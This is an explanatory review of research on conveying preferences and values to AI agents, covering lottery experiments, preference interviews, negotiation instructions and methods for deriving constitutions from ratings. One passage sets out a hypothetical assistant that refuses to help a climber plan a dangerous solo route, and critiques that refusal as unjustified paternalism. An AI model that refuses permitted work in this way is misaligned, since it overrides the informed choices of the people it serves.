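Participants first chose between the two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. In one pair, lottery A pays $3.85 with a probability of 25 per cent and $1.90 otherwise, while lottery B pays $4.70 or $0.80 with equal probability. The average payments are

A: 0.25 × 3.85 + 0.75 × 1.90 ≈ $2.39
B: 0.5 × 4.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = $2.75.

B is worth 36 cents more on average, but half the time it pays less than A ever would. People can reasonably differ about which to take.

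The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing, with their 13 choices still on the screen. They had a reason to write carefully, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent had chosen for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices. For each participant, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from the written instructions, and another from the earlier choices.

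Six of the 13 pairs test for a kind of inconsistency that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The table shows two of these six.

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| High probabilities | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
| Low probabilities | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |

The low probabilities are exactly a quarter of the high ones. People often take the certain $3 from the top row and the 20 per cent chance of $4 from the bottom row, which no agent that maximises expected utility would do. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain $3 implies that

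U($3) > 0.8 × U($4).

Taking the 20 per cent chance of $4 implies that 0.2 × U($4) > 0.25 × U($3). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives

0.8 × U($4) > U($3),

which contradicts the first inequality. In the experiment, 76 per cent of participants showed at least one reversal of this general kind. Someone who makes these two choices and then writes "play it safe" has described only one of them.

### What the instructions left out

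The agent that saw earlier choices predicted 75 per cent of new ones correctly, and the agent that read instructions predicted 71 per cent. Random guessing would be right half the time. The agent that saw choices did clearly better on the easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, and on the pairs that tested for Allais-type reversals. On the harder pairs, where the averages were closer or the lotteries more complicated, the difference was not statistically significant.

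The instructions might have done worse because people wrote them badly or because the agent misread them. To find out which, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each participant's first 13 choices, under the same directions the participant had received. An agent that used these was right 74 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the 75 per cent for the agent that saw the choices themselves. Instructions in ordinary language can evidently carry nearly all the useful information in the choices. Another model, GPT-5.4, also reached 74 per cent with Claude's instructions, so Claude was not the only model that could read them well. GPT-5.4 reached only 71 per cent with instructions it wrote itself, so models also differ in how well they write them.

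Participants wrote their instructions while looking at their first 13 choices, but an agent using those instructions predicted only 69 per cent of them correctly. The agent predicted later choices better for participants whose instructions fitted the first 13 better. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the difficulty of putting preferences into words.

That difficulty was greatest for people whose choices follow no simple rule. The two agents were about equally accurate for participants who showed no Allais-type reversals. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.4 percentage points for the agent that read instructions and 2.2 points for the agent that saw choices. Someone who always prefers the higher average can say so in one line, but someone who only sometimes accepts a lower average in exchange for certainty may not know that they do.

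### Choosing the better agent

Before making their new choices, participants had to decide whether an agent acting for them should use their earlier choices or their instructions, and 59 per cent picked their earlier choices. About 65 per cent picked an agent at least as good as the alternative, but this counts every tie as a success. The other source would have been better for a quarter of the people who relied on their choices and nearly half of those who relied on their instructions.

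Participants mostly acted on their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Those who relied on their instructions expected them to do 7.3 points better than their choices, but the instructions did 4.1 points worse. When people explained their decision, 77 per cent mentioned the AI's ability and only 50 per cent mentioned their own ability to communicate. This may be why they missed the problem, which lay more in their own writing than in the AI.

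### When instructions and choices conflict

Claude was right 72 per cent of the time when it had both the instructions and the choices, which was worse than with the choices alone. Agents given only the instructions and agents given only the choices disagreed on a quarter of the questions. On those questions, Claude with both sources followed the instructions 66 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 followed them only 52 per cent of the time, and having both sources barely reduced its accuracy.

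Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training on a constitution may make Claude adhere more strictly to what people say they want. They did not test this, and the two models differ in many other ways.

Following the instructions was a smaller error than it sounds. The two Claude agents disagreed on 25 per cent of questions, and the one that saw choices was four points more accurate overall. Each question had only two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The agent that saw choices must therefore have been right in about 58 per cent of the conflicts and the other in 42 per cent. An agent also has a good reason to give instructions extra weight, because people may write them to change their own behaviour. Someone who has gambled too much and writes "take fewer risks from now on" does not want an agent that continues the old pattern. The experiment could not credit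 an agent for this, since it judged each one by how well it predicted what the participant then did.

### How consistent the participants were

A four-point gap amounts to about half a question out of 13. It looks larger when compared with the best score any agent could have achieved, which depends on how consistently people choose. If a participant would take lottery A 60 per cent of the time, even the best possible predictor will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

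Asking the same question twice would measure this consistency directly, but the two rounds of questions contain many similar pairs and no exact repeats. Ellis and Huang do provide indirect evidence. They also fitted a standard economic model to each participant, with one number for aversion to risk and another for how randomly the person chooses. According to this model, the median participant had a clear favourite, an option they would take more than 75 per cent of the time, in only eight of the 13 pairs.

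Suppose that such a person takes their favourite 90 per cent of the time in those eight pairs and 60 per cent of the time in the other five. The best possible predictor would be right in

(8 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.6) / 13 ≈ 78 per cent

of cases. If the person answered the same 13 questions twice, the two sets of answers would match only about 70 per cent of the time, since a match requires either taking the favourite twice or rejecting it twice. On these assumptions, an agent that is right 75 per cent of the time is already close to the limit, and there is little room for a large gap between any two good methods. The economic model itself predicted 76 per cent of the new choices, no better statistically than the agent that saw choices.

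The experiment also involved small sums of money and nothing people might be ashamed of. Ellis and Huang chose lotteries partly to avoid cases in which people say what sounds good or give in to temptation, but these cases are common with moral values. A manager might write that an agent should always tell customers about defects, although her own emails often leave them out. An agent trained on the emails would predict her conduct better, but she may regard that conduct as a failing. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choices alone can't show which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes, and the manager's written statement is at least evidence of what she would count as one. The lottery result is therefore a good reason to distrust people's descriptions of their habits, but a weaker reason to follow their habits rather than their stated principles.

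### Having the model ask

Ellis and Huang's participants had to decide for themselves what an agent needed to know. Alternatively, the model can interview people. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead.

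Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4's score was the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the participant said "no", it scored 0.2.

GPT-4 generally predicted people's preferences better after interviewing them than with no information about them, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only when it asked about invented examples. Interviews beat written paragraphs less consistently, in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs on all three subjects, but with only 20 to 30 people using each method, the difference on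 the moral question was not statistically significant. People generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing, and often less.

For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The participant had presumably thought of familiar addresses when writing and recognised .edu as acceptable only on seeing it. Asking about a concrete case can reveal such exceptions before the agent has to act on the rule.

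The moral interviews worked in the same way. One person said it was ethical to steal bread for a starving child. When asked about someone who could afford the bread but found the shop closed, the person said it was not, because it would damage the store. In a short written paragraph about theft, the same person might have mentioned need and left out the harm to the shopkeeper.

An interview might also change people's views by suggesting what matters. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared how people judged the test cases after an interview and after writing alone, and found no such effect. But this was a mild test, because the interview lasted five minutes and the model was told to ask questions, whereas experiments on persuasion use models to try to change people's minds.

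### Preferences that people have not yet formed

An interview can only reveal a preference the person already has. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often need to learn something before they can form one. A novice buying hiking boots may not know that the depth of the sole's grooves affects which terrain the boots are safe on, so a question about groove depth gets no useful answer.

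One study asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could state a preference, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation, and all of them asked for help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. The features that needed each kind of help varied from person to person. The study did not check whether these new preferences would last or lead to a sweater that people liked.

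The researchers then built simulated shoppers who began with few preferences and formed others only after a suitable question, example or explanation. Each shopper had a target item in a catalogue of clothes, films or books. The agent talked with the shopper for up to five turns and recommended five items, from which the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but when it had to help the shopper form them, the shopper got the right item only 27.6 per cent of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 per cent in any catalogue when they had to help in this way.

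These shoppers follow fixed rules, so the percentages don't predict how often real customers would be dissatisfied. But the gap between 94.3 and 27.6 per cent can't come from poor searching alone. Agents often asked many questions, a median of nine for GPT-5.2, when the shopper needed examples or an explanation instead. Their reports also left out features that the shopper needed to recognise the right item.

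The simulation avoids a harder problem by giving each shopper a target in advance, which a good agent helps them discover. If someone has no settled view about, say, how much risk to take with a pension, the examples an agent chooses may partly determine the view they form. Two agents that show different examples could then lead the same person to different decisions and still each satisfy them.

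Questions also take people's time and patience. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a chatbot that has information about how preferences vary across users but not about what this user wants. It must weigh a better answer against the annoyance of another question. Suppose an agent estimates an 80 per cent chance that a traveller wants an aisle seat, and the traveller loses 5 points for a wrong seat and 0.5 for answering a question. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should ask. At 95 per cent the expected loss is 0.25, so it should book the aisle seat. With a moral preference, a wrong guess may harm someone other than the user, so the agent should ask more often than it would if only the user were affected.

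### Skill in instructing an agent

If people differ in how well they can describe what they want, they will get different results from the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2025) with a task in which everyone wanted the same thing. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could always get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could always pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair of agents was bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Participants earned more if their agents got more of it, and could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

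The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating in person. If only the model's skill had mattered, the results should have varied no more than they do when agents repeat the same instructions. Participants' characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, and numerical summaries of the wording of their instructions explained 63 per cent. These percentages should not be added, because the agents knew nothing about their owners, so these characteristics could affect the results only through what the owners wrote. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to align an agent with one's goal "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality.

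Part of this skill is knowing how an instruction will work out. According to notes on a talk by Imas (Bronevetsky, 2026), poor instructions set strict limits, such as a minimum price, while good ones described a strategy and an overall goal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses a separate negotiation contest, in which many participants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. These participants could state their goal but were wrong about how to reach it. An agent told only the goal might have chosen a better manner.

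Evidence is mixed on whether a better model may also help. Imas and his colleagues found that better models made little difference. In an experiment at Anthropic, however, 69 people briefed agents that then traded their belongings without further help. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people represented by the stronger of two Claude models closed about two more deals on average, and that those who lost out did not notice. As with the lotteries, people were poor judges of how well an agent served them.

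Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill either. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, participants who felt comfortable writing instructions for others got no better predictions from their own instructions, while those who did better on a short reasoning test got more accurate ones.

One way to help people who write poor instructions is to have a model draft the instructions from their past choices and let them correct the draft. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) objects that many methods of learning preferences produce representations that users cannot easily inspect or adjust, but anyone could read an instruction such as "you take the safe option unless the other pays at least a third more". The draft would capture habits that people had never noticed in themselves, and they could strike out any they would rather not pass on. A version of the lottery experiment could test whether these corrections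 would make the agent more faithful to people's values or just restore the errors in their original instructions.

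## Drawing principles from people's stated reasons

A rating records which answer someone preferred, but not why. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore think developers who train models on ratings are learning the wrong thing, and should look for the values and reasons behind people's preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 79 per cent didn't define what a value is. The researchers searched for work that cited four influential studies, including one by Christiano and colleagues and one by Ouyang and colleagues, so they were likely to find a lot of preference learning.

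### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference only ranks two options. It can mean that someone tends to choose one, likes it more or judges it better overall, but it never includes the reason. People construct their preferences from richer ideas, such as honesty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate. Suppose a patient prefers a blunt doctor to a gentle one. If she values honesty, she may also want a chatbot to tell her that her novel is dull, but she may not if she just likes short appointments. A developer who knows only which doctor she chose can't tell which reason she had.

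Some values also lack a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet also not consider them equally good. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives every option a score. If staying and leaving both score 10, a slightly higher salary abroad would raise leaving to perhaps 10.1, and the model would then favor leaving, but such a small raise often wouldn't decide the choice for someone torn between freedom and security.

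Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and may refuse to harm others. They argue that much training on ratings already works this way. For example, a contractor who judges which of two answers is more truthful is applying a standard, regardless of which answer she would enjoy more.

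### Six possible targets

Gabriel separates six things that an AI system could follow, each with its own difficulty.

| Target | What the system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user says | It may take them too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | The user may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they want | People make choices that harm themselves or others |
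| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and well informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is good for the user | Stealing can be in someone's interest and still be wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the user or society sees it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Behaviour is a particularly poor guide to emergencies, because few people have faced one. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. A system that gave them only what they seemed to want could prolong their deprivation.

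Gabriel favours principles based on values, partly because they can combine the other targets. For example, a system could follow its user's instructions unless this would harm someone else. Principles can also cover animals, the natural world and people not yet born, none of which give instructions or rate answers. Developers do not need to settle whether objective moral facts exist, because in practice a system would follow people's beliefs about value.

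### The case for preferences

Preferences are easier to work with than values. People can express a preference without defining what they are judging, and a developer can test a model of their preferences by checking whether it predicts their next choice. No comparable test shows whether a developer has correctly identified someone's deepest values.

Relying on preferences also limits a developer's power to decide what is good for people. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines unjustified paternalism as offering someone only the options one considers best for them, without sufficient justification. Suppose a climber asks for help planning a dangerous solo route, and the assistant refuses because safety is in his interest. He may understand the risk and think it worth taking. The refusal would be just as paternalistic if the developer claimed that the climber really valued safety.

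There is also a mathematical argument for adding up preferences, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that an AI and everyone it serves maximise expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the AI prefers *x* to *y* whenever all of them do. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

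U(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + *w*₂U₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*x*).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real people don't meet these conditions. Someone torn between freedom and security has no complete ranking of options for a utility function to represent. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, most participants made at least one pair of choices that conflicts with expected utility. The theorem also doesn't determine which preferences to collect. Most users may tell a developer that they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether the copyright holders should have a veto.

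The two sides partly agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, and the good assistant they describe must still learn what each user wants. Principles are most useful for deciding when a preference should count, such as when a user wants help hurting someone. But if only developers write the principles, they regain the power that makes paternalism a concern, so researchers have tried to get principles from the public.

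### Voting on principles and comparing values

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Collective Constitutional AI*, an early attempt in which participants proposed principles for an AI and voted on one another's proposals. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), the project used an online platform, Pol.is, to find statements with support across groups that usually disagree. This can give a different result from a simple majority. If one group has 700 people and another has 300, a statement supported by 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second has 66 per cent support overall. A statement supported by 60 per cent of each group has only 60 per cent support overall, but is more acceptable to the smaller group.

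Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the statements were too vague to guide a model. Their examples include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people could vote for the second while expecting opposite advice about abortion. The critics chose these examples while arguing for their own method, so the examples may not be typical. Still, a vote on a short statement can't show what each voter understood by it.

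Their alternative uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value. A chatbot interviewed participants about what an AI should consider when answering a particular request, and summarised each value on a card. For a request from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one card described encouraging her to make her own choice, and another described helping her find people with more life experience.

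Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for that situation. These judgments form a moral graph, in which each link records a situation, a value and another value that people considered wiser in that situation. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive requests. They report that 89.1 per cent felt well represented and 89 per cent thought the graph fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts.

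These figures are good evidence that people accepted the procedure, but Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for future work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later extended the search for richer accounts of value beyond AI to institutions.

### Inferring principles from ratings

Voting and interviews require people to do something new, whereas developers already have large collections of ratings. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked backwards from ratings to principles. They looked for the list *c*, with at most *n* principles, that maximises

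agreement(*p*, *p*(*c*)),

where *p* is the set of choices the raters made, *p*(*c*) is the set a language model makes when it follows the list, and agreement is the percentage that match.

Their program shows a model each pair of answers with the rater's choice and asks for principles that could explain the choice. It groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each predicts the ratings. To check that the resulting lists contain real information, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of human ratings. Using principles inferred from 65 reversed ratings, a model matched 66 per cent of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 27 per cent without the principles.

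A list of principles can predict ratings without containing the raters' reasons. If the more accurate answer is usually the longer one, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more accurate answer" will predict the ratings almost equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that more than one list can fit the same ratings.

### Using the reasons that raters give

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how guesses about a rater's reasons can go wrong. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The two candidate answers are both requests for clarification, and the rater prefers the longer one. The rater explains that the shorter answer seemed dismissive because it included a request to rephrase the question in English. A model given only the preference might infer instead that the rater likes detail.

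Grounded Constitutional AI starts from HelpSteer2, which contains ratings with written reasons, and the PRISM survey, which contains people's own descriptions of how AI should behave. A language model turns each reason into one or more general principles and splits each description into separate principles. The method then groups similar principles, and a model summarises the most central ones in each group.

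One rating shows the first step. A user asks a chatbot to explain a topic in depth but doesn't name the topic. Both answers ask which topic the user has in mind, but one also promises simple language, examples, manageable steps and a summary.

- **Rating:** the second answer is slightly better.
- **Reason:** it offers a more structured and detailed plan, and makes clearer how the explanation will proceed.
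- **Principle:** give a clear, detailed plan or outline, and use structured, specific information to avoid confusion.

The principle keeps the rater's reason but omits the situation, partly because the researchers told the model to leave out specific details so that the principles would apply widely. This user had asked for depth, but someone who wants the time of the next train doesn't need an outline. The moral graph avoids this problem by attaching each value to a situation, but this requires judgments about many more situations.

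To select principles drawn from raters' reasons, Bell and colleagues used the score

correct predictions / (relevant ratings + 9).

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. Suppose a principle against dangerous advice applies to five ratings and predicts all five correctly. It scores 5/14, or about 0.36. A principle about clear structure that applies to 500 ratings and predicts 350 of them correctly scores 350/509, or about 0.69. Important safety principles can therefore score lower than ordinary advice about style, particularly if the chatbot already behaves so well that raters seldom see it do harm.

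The survey descriptions help fill this gap. Words connected with fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of the descriptions but only 0.7 per cent of the raters' reasons, and words connected with safety appeared in 10.7 and 2.5 per cent respectively. Bell and colleagues therefore took five principles from each collection. They ranked the survey principles by how similar the statements in each group were, using similarity as a sign of consensus. It is a rough sign, because people who use similar words about fairness may still disagree about what is fair.

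### Comparing two lists

For comparison, Bell and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to produce a second list of ten principles from the same ratings, without using the reasons or the survey. Almost all of these principles were about answering clearly, helpfully and in detail. The grounded list also included avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. The researchers showed both lists to 51 adults in the United States, who made the following choices.

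| Question | Grounded list | Ratings-only list | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred for personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preferred for governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Bell and colleagues report that the grounded list won 74 per cent of judgments on coherence and 71 per cent on acceptability, but these figures leave out ties. Only about half of everyone who answered chose it on either question. The preference for personal use is much clearer, with 41 of 51 people in favour and a margin of error from roughly 68 to 89 per cent. That margin accounts only for which people took part. The researchers tested one list from each method, and another pair might have given a different result.

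The survey also can't show how much the raters' reasons helped, because the grounded list drew on the PRISM descriptions as well. Across the questions about personal use and governing AI, participants mentioned safety, ethics or fairness in 70 explanations, all of which favoured the grounded list. The PRISM descriptions mention these subjects more often than the raters' reasons do. A fairer test would compare four lists made from the same ratings: one from the ratings alone, one that adds the reasons, one that adds the descriptions, and one that adds both.

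The advantage disappeared when another 50 people each rated six individual principles without seeing the full lists. They showed no significant preference for either list's principles, whether for personal use or for governing AI. The ratings-only principles scored slightly higher on fairness (4.33 out of 5, versus 4.08). Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simple explanation is that few people object to "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", and someone who reads it alone can't see that the rest of the list never mentions harm.

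Participants had to imagine how a model would behave under each list. Half of the 20 explanations that favoured the ratings-only list said it would produce more direct answers, which may or may not be true. People in the lottery experiment were often wrong about which source of information would make an agent serve them better, and predicting how ten principles would affect every kind of conversation is much harder.

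Bell and colleagues describe their lists as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify. The scores do not measure public support for the principles, because the contributors never saw the finished versions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, by contrast, people voted on the statements themselves.

### From a preferred list to a trained model

Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, one on each list. The copies performed almost equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and labelled the answers themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of answers from the copy trained on the grounded list and 37 per cent of the other copy's answers.

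This is some evidence that a list's content can affect a model's behaviour, but the test favoured the list that mentioned harm. One ratings-only principle was to answer the user's specific request directly, so a model that complied with a harmful request may have been following its list. Nobody compared the models' answers to everyday questions, where directness might have been an advantage. For ethical reasons, the researchers also did not show the answers to the survey participants, so it is unknown whether people who preferred a list would have preferred the model trained on it.

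The result also depends on how a model interprets the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this to how judges use earlier cases to decide what a general rule requires. For example, the principle "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" doesn't settle whether a model should tell a worried parent which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A developer could attach some of the original ratings to each principle as precedents.

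The raters' reasons could help here too, but Bell and colleagues left them out of their finished list. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest this may matter, since models trained on rules with explanations were less likely to twist a rule to justify harm. A constitution could include a short reason with each principle, for example that being asked to rephrase in English can make a user feel dismissed.

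### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People may give a reason that had little to do with their choice. A rater who picked an answer because it flattered her might sincerely explain that it was clearer. The method would then produce a principle about clarity and miss the effect of flattery. Inverse Constitutional AI might detect that effect, because it looks for whatever predicts the ratings. A developer who wants to find biases in existing ratings should therefore not rely on raters' explanations.

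People's inaccurate explanations of their choices can still help a developer decide how a model should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that reasons can justify people's actions even if, as some psychologists suspect, reasons don't usually cause those actions. If a rater would defend choosing an answer for its clarity but be embarrassed to defend choosing it for its flattery, clarity is probably the better principle to teach. But people also give reasons because those reasons sound respectable, so a developer who relies on a rater's reason has to assume that she would stand by it on reflection.

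Researchers could test some stated reasons by changing one feature of an answer. In the flurk example, they could remove the words "in English" from the shorter answer and ask new raters to compare the two. If most of these raters chose the shorter answer, the tone had probably mattered. If they still preferred the longer one by the same margin, a principle about detail would predict their ratings better, even if many of them cited courtesy.
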